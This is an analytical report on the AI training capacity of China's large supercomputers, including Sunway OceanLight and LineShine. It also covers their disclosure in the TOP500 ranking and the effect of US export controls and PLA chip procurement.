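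OceanLight's owners have never submitted it to the TOP500, so outsiders have argued about whether it is as fast as these figures imply. In 2021, DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reported that David Kahaner, who follows Asian computing, put its FP64 speed at 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Tom's Hardware doubted this figure in *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*, because a prize-winning simulation of a quantum computer on the same machine had reached only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the less demanding 32-bit arithmetic.

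That objection is weak, because the standard benchmark is unusually easy to run near a machine's peak, and scientific programs rarely come close to it. The same simulation also reached 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in mixed precision, which combines 16-bit and higher-precision arithmetic. This is about three-quarters of the FP16 peak calculated above, so the low-precision circuits do work across the whole machine on suitable tasks.

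### Where OceanLight is

The Next Platform places OceanLight at the Wuxi centre. Public notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, list it in Wuxi on one page and in "(maybe) Qingdao", about 500 kilometres to the north, on another. The original plan was to put it in Jinan. Feldman (2018), in *Prototypes of Chinas Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*, wrote that the Sunway exascale machine would go to the national centre there, whose director expected it in late 2020 or early 2021. Qingdao is plausible because a marine science laboratory there helped to develop the prototype, according to China Daily's *Superfast computer starts up in Shandong* (2018).

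The new Sunway computer seems most likely to be in Wuxi. In *环球产业对话之863计划*, a March 2026 report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, 林 refers to the Wuxi centre's "new-generation" Sunway system after a visit there. But when the quantum simulation won its prize, the Wuxi Municipal People's Government (2021) announced only that the centre had participated in the project and that the team had used "a New Sunway Supercomputer". If the computer were in Wuxi, the city government might have been expected to say so.

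Reports also differ about the host. *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* locates the machine at NRCPC, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Faces Frontier in Gordon Bell Prize* names the University of Science and Technology of China as the operator. For a register of large computers, the host matters more than the city, because a university or national centre is a civilian host that a civilian regulator can write to. If NRCPC kept the machine on its own premises, and NRCPC is closely tied to Jiangnan, OceanLight might be military-run.

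Someone compiling a register from publications could also get the number of machines wrong. Lockwood lists node counts of 107,520, 107,250 and 107,136 for OceanLight. The second is probably a typing error, since The Next Platform's article also contains the first. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives 102,400. A Sunway cabinet holds 1,024 nodes, so 102,400 nodes fill exactly 100 cabinets and 107,520 fill exactly 105. These two counts may be rounded figures for one computer, figures for the same computer at different dates, or figures for two computers. Tom's Hardware took a job on 19.2 million cores as evidence of a new supercomputer, but OceanLight has nearly 42 million cores, so the job could have run on less than half of it.

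The differences in node count hardly affect an estimate of training time, but they would matter to an inspector, who needs an address and has to know whether a second site exists. The Chinese government could declare both, but the owner's address would not be enough, because the Wuxi centre has an AI computing site in Yan'an, more than a thousand kilometres away.

### The BaGuaLu experiment

The best public evidence of how OceanLight performs on AI comes from BaGuaLu, an experiment presented in 2022 at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. The team came from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to The Next Platform, and none of these is a military body.

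The team ran training for a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 96,000 nodes, with more than 37 million cores. The machine sustained 1.002 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in mixed precision, about 19% of those nodes' FP16 peak. The team also showed that its software could handle a model with 174 trillion parameters.

These parameter counts are very large even for 2026, when DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion. But BaGuaLu's model, like DeepSeek's, was a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small "router" that chooses one or a few of them for each token. If a developer replaces 10 experts with 1,000 of the same size and the router still chooses one, the layer has a hundred times as many parameters but does almost the same amount of arithmetic for each token.

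The total number of parameters therefore depends mostly on how much memory the machine has. Its 96,000 nodes have 96 gigabytes each, or 9.2 million gigabytes in total. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 174 trillion parameters needs about 2.8 million gigabytes, and the 14.5-trillion-parameter version needed only about 230,000. The Next Platform had assumed that the smaller version already filled the machine, so it could not see how the larger one would fit.

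Training compute depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and on the number of tokens, so it cannot be calculated from either of BaGuaLu's parameter counts alone. A dense model of 14.5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb), would need about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take 800 years at BaGuaLu's speed. A one-hour test at the same speed uses 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/2,800 of the EU's threshold.

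The press missed this distinction. The paper's title said the team was "targeting" brain-scale models, meaning models with nearly as many parameters as a brain has connections between neurons. Tom's Hardware presented the target as an achievement in its headline, *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*. The paper shows that the software runs at that size, but it does not present a finished model that could do anything useful.

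### How long OceanLight would need

The team measured BaGuaLu's speed on most of the computer, which allows a better estimate of training time than is possible for any Tianhe machine. The table also includes a more optimistic case, in which better software reaches 40% of peak on all 107,520 nodes.

| Sustained speed (FLOP/s) | Basis | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | BaGuaLu, as measured | under 12 days | about 115 days | 3.2 years |
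| 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 40% of peak, assumed | 5 days | 7 weeks | 16 months |

Under the largest estimate for Tianhe Xingyi, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 41 days, but that estimate was extrapolated from 256 chips to a rumoured 160,000. The 115-day figure for OceanLight is much better supported. About 2,500 H100s running at 40% of their peak would match BaGuaLu's speed.

Training DeepSeek's V4 took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OceanLight could do that much arithmetic in about 16 weeks at the measured speed. BaGuaLu also showed that a mixture-of-experts model can run on 96,000 Sunway nodes, whereas the Beihang team did not test one on NUDT's chip.

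But it was a test of speed, and the obstacles to a long run on a full-size Tianhe, including oversized training steps and hardware failures, apply here too. Sixteen weeks is better read as the minimum time with BaGuaLu's software than as a forecast.

Rules based on machine size would probably not cover OceanLight. Its FP16 peak is about 6% of the level at which the revoked American executive order required companies to report a cluster. A training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could apply to it, but only if someone outside the centre knew what had been running on the machine for four months.

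### AI at Wuxi since 2022

More recent published work on OceanLight mostly uses neural networks in scientific simulations. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* describes software for modelling flames at very high pressure, such as those in rocket engines. Tom's Hardware's *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores* covers a project that used an AI model to calculate the quantum behaviour of molecules. Both projects show that research teams can still get nearly the whole machine, or a large part of it, for AI-assisted work. Neither involved training a language model, and if OceanLight has produced a competitive one, its developers have not announced it.

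One reason may be that the chip is hard to program. Programmers must route data between the compute cores themselves, and there is little public documentation. *CodegenBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write efficient code for different processors, includes 20 Sunway problems because models have seen few examples to learn from. If AI systems become good at such work, a team without years of Sunway experience could adapt training software to the machine, and BaGuaLu's 19% might become easy to beat.

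China also has machines better suited to training large models than OceanLight. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes the Sugon 8000, a system designed to connect more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards for both simulation and large-model training. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers for its earlier high-performance computers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2019 rule. A Chinese military planner who wants to train a large model therefore has less reason to ask for OceanLight in 2026 than in 2022.

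Sunway's approach may have more influence on AI through commercial chips. The clearest candidates are the AI accelerator cards made by Tecorigin (太初元碁), a company in Wuxi. Its product chief describes their design as "heterogeneous many-core", a term that also fits Sunway's combination of management and compute cores. 林 presents the Wuxi centre, Tecorigin and a server factory in the nearby city of Xinghua as links in one chain, but does not state that Tecorigin's chip descends from a Sunway processor, so that descent is probable but not documented.

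The figures in 林's report are mostly plans. The Xinghua factory, owned by the company Hanteng, was making 500 to 1,000 servers a month in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 a year within 12 to 18 months. It is also meant to supply the hardware for five planned clusters of 10,000 cards each, in Xinghua, Shijiazhuang, Chengde and elsewhere. The first clusters were due to open in March 2026. Tecorigin has a long-term agreement to supply the factory, but it is unclear how many of the clusters' cards will be Tecorigin's.

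Tecorigin advertises 80 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per cabinet without naming the precision. If the figure is for FP16, about 75 cabinets would match OceanLight's peak. Tecorigin servers run at the Wuxi centre's Yan'an site and at a supercomputing centre in Yancheng, where universities and companies use them. An army unit that wanted this computing power could try to buy the servers and install them on its own base instead of booking time in Wuxi.

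## LineShine at Shenzhen and what public rankings disclose

OceanLight's owners have kept it out of the TOP500, and for years no other Chinese machine of its class appeared there. Then, in June 2026, the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen entered LineShine, which took first place with an FP64 score of 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than a fifth above El Capitan's. LineShine was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) listed no other large new system from China.

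### China's absence from the ranking

Published accounts disagree about when China withdrew from the list. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) dates its absence from 2016, insideHPC (2025) from 2017, *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* (Peddie) from 2019, and Reuters from 2023. The dates probably mark stages of a gradual withdrawal. TaihuLight entered in 2016 and last led the list in 2017. China had 202 machines on the list that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, and its participation then dwindled. Smaller systems presumably kept appearing until about 2023.

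The lack of disclosure is clearer for the largest machines. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the Top500 ranking, said that no benchmark results had arrived for OceanLight or Tianhe-3 (South China Morning Post, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). In 2022 an unnamed Chinese scientist told the same newspaper that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*).

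Dongarra speculated, according to Ling, that China did not submit its machines because taking first place might provoke further American restrictions on technology. Chinese colleagues also told him that they were not permitted to submit, which points to an official decision rather than separate choices by each centre. China's own list of its hundred fastest computers also omits the exascale machines, as insideHPC notes, so the secrecy extended beyond the foreign ranking.

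At the June conference where LineShine debuted, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese entries in the TOP500 with institutions on the American Entity List. Lockwood took this to mean that the United States had used the ranking as a list of targets. The match does not establish this, because the organisations that build China's largest computers include those with the clearest military ties, and they could appear on both lists even if no American official had read the TOP500. But if Chinese officials believed that entering the ranking led to sanctions, they had enough reason to stop submitting entries.

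There are several accounts of why Shenzhen entered LineShine in the public ranking after the earlier silence. Dongarra heard in China that the designers had built it without government funding and so felt free to enter it. Such funding would be odd for a machine in a national centre, unless the claim means only that the central government did not pay. Lockwood heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. The United States had also put the Shenzhen centre on the Entity List in 2021, so the centre had less to lose than an unlisted one. *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought that China as a whole was returning to open competition because it no longer depended on foreign technology. The November list does not support that view so far.

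### A supercomputer without accelerators

LineShine uses a single type of chip, the LX2, whereas most of the fastest supercomputers combine general-purpose processors with accelerators. The LX2 is a Chinese processor with 304 cores, based on the Arm instruction set. Each core contains a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies every number in a short column by every number in a short row and adds the products to a small table. Repeating this step multiplies two large matrices, the main operation in both LINPACK and neural-network training. Because the matrix units are inside the processor, data does not have to travel to a separate accelerator and back.

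Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, puts the LX2's peak at 60.3 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 and 241.2 trillion in FP16. The FP16 peak is four times the FP64 peak, the same ratio as for the Sunway SW26010-Pro. For an H100, the ratio is about 15 when its FP64 matrix units are counted, as the LX2's are here, and 29 when they are not. An LX2 has about a quarter of an H100's speed for AI and draws about as much power, at 690 watts. Dongarra lists 8-bit integers among the number formats, but not FP8.

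The LX2's memory suits AI better than that of the other Chinese supercomputer chips. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory that delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so software needs only about 30 multiply-adds per byte to keep the FP16 units busy. The figure is about 90 for the SW26010-Pro and about 270 for NUDT's MT-3000. But 32 gigabytes is small for a large model. The chip's other 256 gigabytes are ordinary memory, which is about 16 times slower by the measurement Lockwood cites, so a program has to move data into the fast memory before the cores need it.

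The designers have not said who made the chips or by what process, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. Tom's Hardware and Peddie attribute the LX2 to Huawei. This is unconfirmed but plausible, since some of the machine's software comes from Huawei. Lockwood suspects that some of the manufacturing or assembly still relies on foreign factories.

Sources give different node counts for LineShine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes the full machine as 20,480 nodes with two LX2s each. Dongarra gives 22,680 and Lockwood gives 23,552. A cabinet holds 256 nodes, so Lockwood's figure exactly fills the 92 compute cabinets that Peddie reports. Dongarra's figure matches the core count in the TOP500 entry. The most likely explanation is that the centre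 ran the benchmark on about 96% of the computer. At full size, LineShine would have an FP16 peak of about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equal to that of roughly 11,500 H100s and nearly twice that of OceanLight.

### The mixed-precision benchmark and commercial AI clusters

The TOP500's organisers also publish results for HPL-MxP, a benchmark that rewards fast low-precision arithmetic. Like LINPACK, it solves a large system of linear equations, Ax = b, but it does most of the work in low precision:

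1. The computer splits the matrix A into two triangular matrices, L and U, using low-precision arithmetic. This takes nearly all the operations.
2. It uses L and U to find a rough solution x.
3. It calculates the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in FP64.
4. It solves LUd = r for a correction d, adds d to x, and repeats the last two steps until x is as accurate as an FP64 solution.

The score is the number of operations that the ordinary method would need, divided by the time taken. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives these results, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s:

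| Machine | LINPACK (FP64) | HPL-MxP | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.01 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.35 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.20 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

The three machines ahead of LineShine are American government computers with accelerators. If LineShine used as many nodes as it did for LINPACK, it reached about 72% of its FP16 peak, so better software could not have moved it up a place. The test is only a partial guide to AI capability. It measures large matrix multiplications but not the constant exchange of data that training involves, and it covers only machines that their operators enter.

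Microsoft's Eagle came seventh in the main ranking in June, with about a quarter of LineShine's LINPACK score, but its FP16 peak is about a quarter higher than LineShine's. The core count on TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) page corresponds to 14,400 H100s, which have a combined FP16 peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Experts interviewed by Reuters said that LineShine's first place did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California went further and said that if the large cloud companies entered their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". He is very probably right about AI work, but the LINPACK ranking would depend on which chips the companies used. Extrapolating from Eagle's score, I estimate that about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine, and some companies have more than that in one cluster. But Nvidia's B300 has so little FP64 hardware that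 matching LineShine would take well over a million of them, unless the rules allowed FP64 emulation.

LineShine can still train models. Zhou and colleagues used 20,480 nodes to run training for an 11.5-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that predicts the forces between atoms. The run reached 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 24% of peak, in 32-bit arithmetic, which this kind of chemistry requires. When the team used eight times as many nodes and increased the data in proportion, the software kept 90% of its efficiency. These were speed tests, and the only model the team trained fully had about one billion parameters. Tom's Hardware reports 1.54 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for another AI training project on LineShine.

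At that second speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 75 days, compared with 115 days for OceanLight at its measured speed. If a language model could use 40% of LineShine's FP16 peak, the run would take less than four weeks. Nobody has published a test of this, and the network may make that level difficult to reach. Lockwood's reconstruction of the wiring suggests that when every node sends data across the whole machine at once, each gets only about an eighth of its normal bandwidth.

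### Lu Yutong's career and the question of military use

The Shenzhen centre is a civilian institution. Its director, Lu Yutong, is also LineShine's chief designer and a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, but she spent the earlier part of her career at NUDT. Her SCAsia conference biography, *Prof. Lu Yutong*, says she earned all three of her degrees there, directed the system software laboratory in its school of computer science, and had a leading role in designing Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. It does not mention a military rank. *Supercomputing star* (Li, 2019) reports that she applied to NUDT after hearing about Yinhe-1 as a schoolgirl, and that she moved to the Guangzhou centre in 2016.

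Shenzhen Government Online lists her as director of both the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centres. The Guangzhou post is a more current link to NUDT than her degrees, because that centre hosts Tianhe-2A and Tianhe Xingyi and its director presumably deals with NUDT's engineers regularly.

Her career shows that expertise from a military university went into LineShine, and that the machine's director probably knows the people who design the army's computers. They could easily ask her for computing time. Her career does not show that they have asked, or that NUDT helped to build the machine. NUDT has designed supercomputers since the 1980s, so almost any experienced Chinese team probably includes some of its former staff or students. On present evidence, LineShine is defence-linked rather than military-built.

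Evidence of how the machine is used would have to come from job records, contracts or procurement notices like the one that revealed the sale of computing time at Tianjin. The public information points to civilian work. The Guangdong high-performance computing society (广东省高性能计算学会), in *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔"灵晟"超算刷新世界算力纪录* (2026), lists universities, research institutes, manufacturers and drug companies as the intended users, and includes training large scientific models among the applications. Lockwood also met a researcher from outside China who was already using the machine. Foreign users make it less likely that the whole site is secret, though a centre can keep sensitive jobs separate.

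As with the wind-field job at Tianjin, the subject of a calculation often doesn't show whether its purpose is civilian or military. Dongarra's report describes a 10-billion-cell simulation of the airflow around a complete aircraft, and such a simulation could help an airliner manufacturer or a designer of military aircraft.

### What a TOP500 entry tells a regulator

An operator enters the TOP500 by running LINPACK and submitting the result. LineShine's TOP500 entry gives the site, the system's builder, the year of installation, the processor's name and number of cores, the network, the main software, the FP64 peak and LINPACK score, and a power draw of 42.2 megawatts. This information is a good start for a register of large computers. It would have covered most of what the revoked American executive order required companies to report, although LineShine's FP16 peak is only about a ninth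 of that order's threshold.

Outsiders can check some of the figures against each other. The matrix size given in the entry implies that the run took about 3.6 × 10²² operations. Dividing that by the running time Lockwood reports, 16,181 seconds, gives the published score. Dongarra has also inspected the machine.

But the benchmark took only four and a half hours, and the entry contains nothing about the rest of the year. It does not list users, jobs, the company that made the chip, or the FP16 speed, which a rule on AI would need. An authority checking compliance with a cap on training runs would learn little from the entry beyond where to send its questions.

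Operators' incentives would also change if the ranking were used to enforce a limit on computing power. They now want a high place, so they have a reason to run the benchmark on as much of the machine as they can. Under a limit they would want a low score, which they could get by using only half the nodes. The LineShine run apparently left out about 4% of the nodes, presumably for innocent reasons, and readers could not have learned this from the entry alone.

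A supercomputer's absence from public rankings means little by itself. China's national laboratories do not participate, but neither does the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, according to The Next Platform, nor do most companies with large AI clusters.

Scientific papers have filled some of the gaps. In August 2025, ten months before LineShine entered the ranking, *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* described a pilot system with 256 nodes of LX2 chips, enough to fill one cabinet. Zhou and colleagues also tested their software on a second Chinese exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has 45,056 accelerators. Their combined FP16 peak is about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equal to more than 21,000 H100s. CNIS also has a higher FP64 peak than JUPITER,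 the German machine in fifth place, but it is not in the top ten. A regulator who relied on the ranking would therefore miss a Chinese computer with nearly twice LineShine's capacity for AI.

Academic teams describe their machines partly because they compete for prizes. LineShine's users submitted 14 papers for the 2026 Gordon Bell awards, the main prizes in supercomputing. Engineers at a military site gain less from publishing and need permission to do it. The papers from the aerodynamics centre in Mianyang named its processors, but they described particular calculations and were not meant to list all its computers.

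## American export controls on Chinese supercomputing since 2015

The Shenzhen centre had been on the US Entity List for five years when LineShine took first place in the TOP500. Dongarra credits the machine to the centre and a company called Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, a name the US government had listed as an alias of the centre.

The US Entity List is the only control on computing power that names the organisations behind China's large supercomputers. It restricts their suppliers. The US Commerce Department has no authority over a computer in Changsha, but it can penalise a company that sends parts there without a licence. Because this doesn't require the Chinese army's consent, the list can affect a military-run machine as easily as a civilian one, if the machine depends on parts the United States can withhold.

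### How a listing works

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To list an organisation, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

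Once an organisation is on the Entity List, anyone who wants to send it an item covered by the American export regulations needs a licence, whether the organisation is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. The Commerce Department gives no warning before a listing. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that advance notice would let a buyer stock up or invent new aliases.

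The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) is the second of three rules that cover most of the organisations behind the Tianhe, Sunway and Shenzhen machines.

| Date | Bodies listed | Reason given | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; the Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centres | Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
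| June 2019 | Sugon; three companies in the Hygon chip group; the Jiangnan Institute | Sugon's military customers and its stakes in the Hygon companies; Jiangnan's PLA owner | Presumption of denial |
| April 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; a Shanghai chip design centre; the Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou centres | Buying American items for activities that support the military, its modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

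The bureau's stated reasons became less specific over time. In 2015 it named two computers and said what they were used for. In 2021 it covered seven bodies in one sentence, whose "and/or" wording doesn't make clear whether the Shenzhen centre had run weapons calculations or merely had a customer in the army. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the time that supercomputing was vital to perhaps almost all modern weapons (Martin, Bloomberg, 2021). That explains why the United States worries about such centres in general, but it isn't evidence about any particular centre.

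The 2019 rule also revised NUDT's entry, because the university had been buying goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University" at four unlisted addresses. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence technology", and all four addresses were in the same district of Changsha as the listed one, but an exporter who only compared names would have missed the match. The bureau added the alias and addresses, and changed NUDT's licence policy to a presumption of denial. *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)* (2026), a compilation of official lists, shows that the university was still listed in April 2026, by then with four aliases and eight addresses.

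The Commerce Department has since listed more of the industry, adding the server maker Inspur in 2023 and several Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025. In March 2025 it also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions behind the BaGuaLu experiment on OceanLight. NRCPC, the probable builder of the Sunway machines, does not appear in any of the three rules in the table, although the Jiangnan Institute does.

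### Foreign-made chips

An ordinary listing covers American goods but not chips made abroad with American software and machinery. This is a large gap because factories in Taiwan make many of the world's advanced chips that way. The 2021 listing of Phytium did not by itself stop Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) from making Phytium's chips, according to a source quoted in Caixin Global's *US Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021). The United States had already closed this gap for the telecommunications company Huawei with a **foreign direct product rule**.

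The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the method to supercomputing. A chip made outside the United States now needs an American licence if it meets two conditions:

1. It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose main equipment is.
2. The seller knows that a body marked with "footnote 4" on the Entity List is involved in the transaction, or that the chip is for a supercomputer in China.

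The bureau applied footnote 4 to 28 Chinese organisations, including NUDT, the Jiangnan Institute, Phytium, Sugon, the Hygon companies and all seven national centres in the table. It explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, so conventional controls would not limit what American technology contributed to their work.

The rule's supercomputer provision applies no matter who owns the machine. It covers design, manufacture, installation, operation and repair, and allows no licence exceptions, so a covered spare part needs a licence whether it is for a weather computer or a weapons laboratory. This removes the need to prove that a civilian centre has military users. But the requirement applies only if the seller knows, or has good reason to suspect, where the part is going, and a middleman can hide that.

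The bureau expected the controls on exports for supercomputers and chip factories to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced chips and computers containing them. It evidently thought most suppliers would give up the sales instead of applying.

### The legal definition of a supercomputer

The 2022 rule defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 × 10¹⁵ in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. According to the current text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, this volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor covered by racks 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high. That is room for 400 racks, though the volume can also include adjacent floors and the gaps between racks.

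The volume limit is presumably meant to distinguish one tightly connected machine from a large building full of unrelated servers. An operator could in principle escape the definition by spreading the hardware out. This might work for a machine just above the limit, but LineShine would have to cover about 17,000 square metres, and the longer cables would slow its network.

Modern hardware easily reaches the export rule's limit. Seven Sunway OceanLight cabinets would be enough, as would four LineShine cabinets or 31 of NUDT's MT-3000 cabinets. Even the smallest estimate for Tianhe Xingyi is twice the limit. The rule therefore covers military-built supercomputers that fall far below the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order.

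The definition is an uneven measure of AI capacity, though, because it ignores FP16. About 1,500 H100s would meet it if their FP64 matrix units count. At 40% of peak, they could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in six and a half months. A LineShine-type machine at the limit would need about two years at the same share of peak. A cluster of AI chips with little FP64 or 32-bit capacity could be more powerful than either and still fall outside the definition. The bureau deals with such clusters separately by restricting advanced AI chips based on each chip's performance.

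### Intel's accelerators and the Matrix-2000

The controls' first large effect was on Tianhe-2. NUDT had planned to replace the machine's Intel accelerators with Intel's next model, Knights Landing, and roughly double its speed. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gives the original target as more than 100 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2016.

Intel told The Register that in August 2014 the Commerce Department had informed it that it needed a licence to supply certain Inspur supercomputer projects. Intel applied, and the department turned it down (The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015)). The February 2015 listing then extended the licence requirement to all American companies' sales of items covered by the regulations to NUDT or the three centres.

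NUDT showed the design of its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, in July 2015, five months after the listing. Designing such a chip from scratch takes far longer than that, so the university must have started before the listing. According to WikiChip, an online reference on processors, NUDT was already planning the chip and the ban sped up its work. Dongarra gives a slightly different account in HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator and Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017), saying that NUDT took about two years after the embargo to design and implement the replacement. Both accounts could be right if the plan existed in 2015 and most of the engineering came later.

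The new chip has 128 cores, each of which can do 16 FP64 operations per clock cycle. At 1.2 gigahertz this gives:

128 × 16 × 1.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.46 × 10¹² FLOP/s

The Matrix-2000 was almost two and a half times as fast as the Intel accelerator it replaced. Sources disagree about how it compares with Intel's Knights Landing, which NUDT could not buy. Dongarra called their performance about the same, while WikiChip says the Matrix-2000 was "not nearly as powerful". Knights Landing chips peaked at roughly 3 trillion FLOP/s, so Dongarra's description is more accurate for arithmetic alone. But the Matrix-2000 used ordinary memory with a bandwidth of about 154 gigabytes a second, while Intel's chip also had a small fast memory that delivered over 400. NUDT's chip was probably well behind on programs limited by memory bandwidth.

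The upgrade was also late. NUDT had hoped to install the new chips by 2016, but in September 2017 the work was only a quarter complete, and the upgraded machine first appeared on the TOP500 in June 2018. Its planned peak in 2017 was 95 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, compared with over 110 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the plan with Intel parts, according to WikiChip. The ban therefore appears to have delayed the Guangzhou centre's upgrade by one to two years and reduced its intended speed by about a seventh. This is the best available measure of the controls' effect, because it is rare to know what a centre would have bought without them.

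Tianhe-2A kept its Intel general-purpose processors. Export controls cannot recall chips that a company has already delivered.

### Phytium and TSMC

Phytium, a chip designer in Tianjin, is the clearest case of an American control affecting a supplier to a military-run computer. The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) reported that Phytium designed the chips in the Mianyang aerodynamics centre's computer with American software, and that a Taiwanese factory made them. The factory's owner, TSMC, said it was unaware of any products destined for military use, Taiwan News reported.

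The United States listed Phytium the day after the article appeared. According to an unnamed source in *US-China tech war* (Feng and Pan, 2021), TSMC stopped taking new orders from Phytium within about a week but would complete existing ones. TSMC declined to comment. If the source was right, TSMC went further than the law then required, perhaps because it expected a rule like the one for Huawei. The October 2022 rule made a licence compulsory.

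The South China Morning Post reported that Phytium then had to supply its server customers from its stock of 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese factories could not yet produce in bulk. Losing the factory was more serious than losing a supplier of finished processors would have been, because a designer can replace an Intel chip with its own only if a factory will make it.

It is less clear that the listings harmed the army. The Mianyang machine already had its chips, and a petascale computer needs only a few thousand processors, few enough to come from a stockpile. Experts told Feng and Pan that the listings could hurt China's supercomputing programme without much affecting its military technology.

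### Nvidia chips in military tenders

Chinese military units publish tenders for many of their purchases. The data company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. Its report, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), describes a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and ordinary commercial dealers, and concludes that the PLA kept acquiring A100, A800, H100 and H800 chips for years after the controls began.

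According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and military academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or A800. The number of chips they received is harder to establish, because a request may not have led to a delivery and could be for a single card or for dozens. Some requests had nothing to do with evading the October 2022 controls, because the period begins more than three years before them.

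Purchase records give smaller but more certain numbers. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American research organisation that investigates illicit networks, reports contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips cost the equivalent of $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and some were hidden in large orders for many products. Techzine's *Supermicro servers in the hands of Chinese universities* reports that two listed universities with ties to the PLA bought A100 chips. Beihang University, whose researchers tested the MT-3000, bought four, and the Harbin Institute of Technology bought eight.

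These quantities are small for training. If all 56 chips in the C4ADS count were H100s, their combined FP16 peak would be about the same as that of three and a half of NUDT's MT-3000 cabinets. At 40% of that peak, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 17 months. The chips are much more useful for running or adapting an existing model. According to Reuters, the PLA Air Force Medical University in Xi'an has sought eight H200s. Together, these would have enough memory to run a published model with several hundred billion parameters.

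The true total is probably larger. C4ADS (2026) thinks restricted chips reach Chinese users by three routes, and direct purchase by universities is only one of them. Secret military units are also unlikely to publish what they buy, and listed universities may rent chips instead of buying them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* describes a listed university that was seeking to rent access to H200s, which would leave no chips on its premises.

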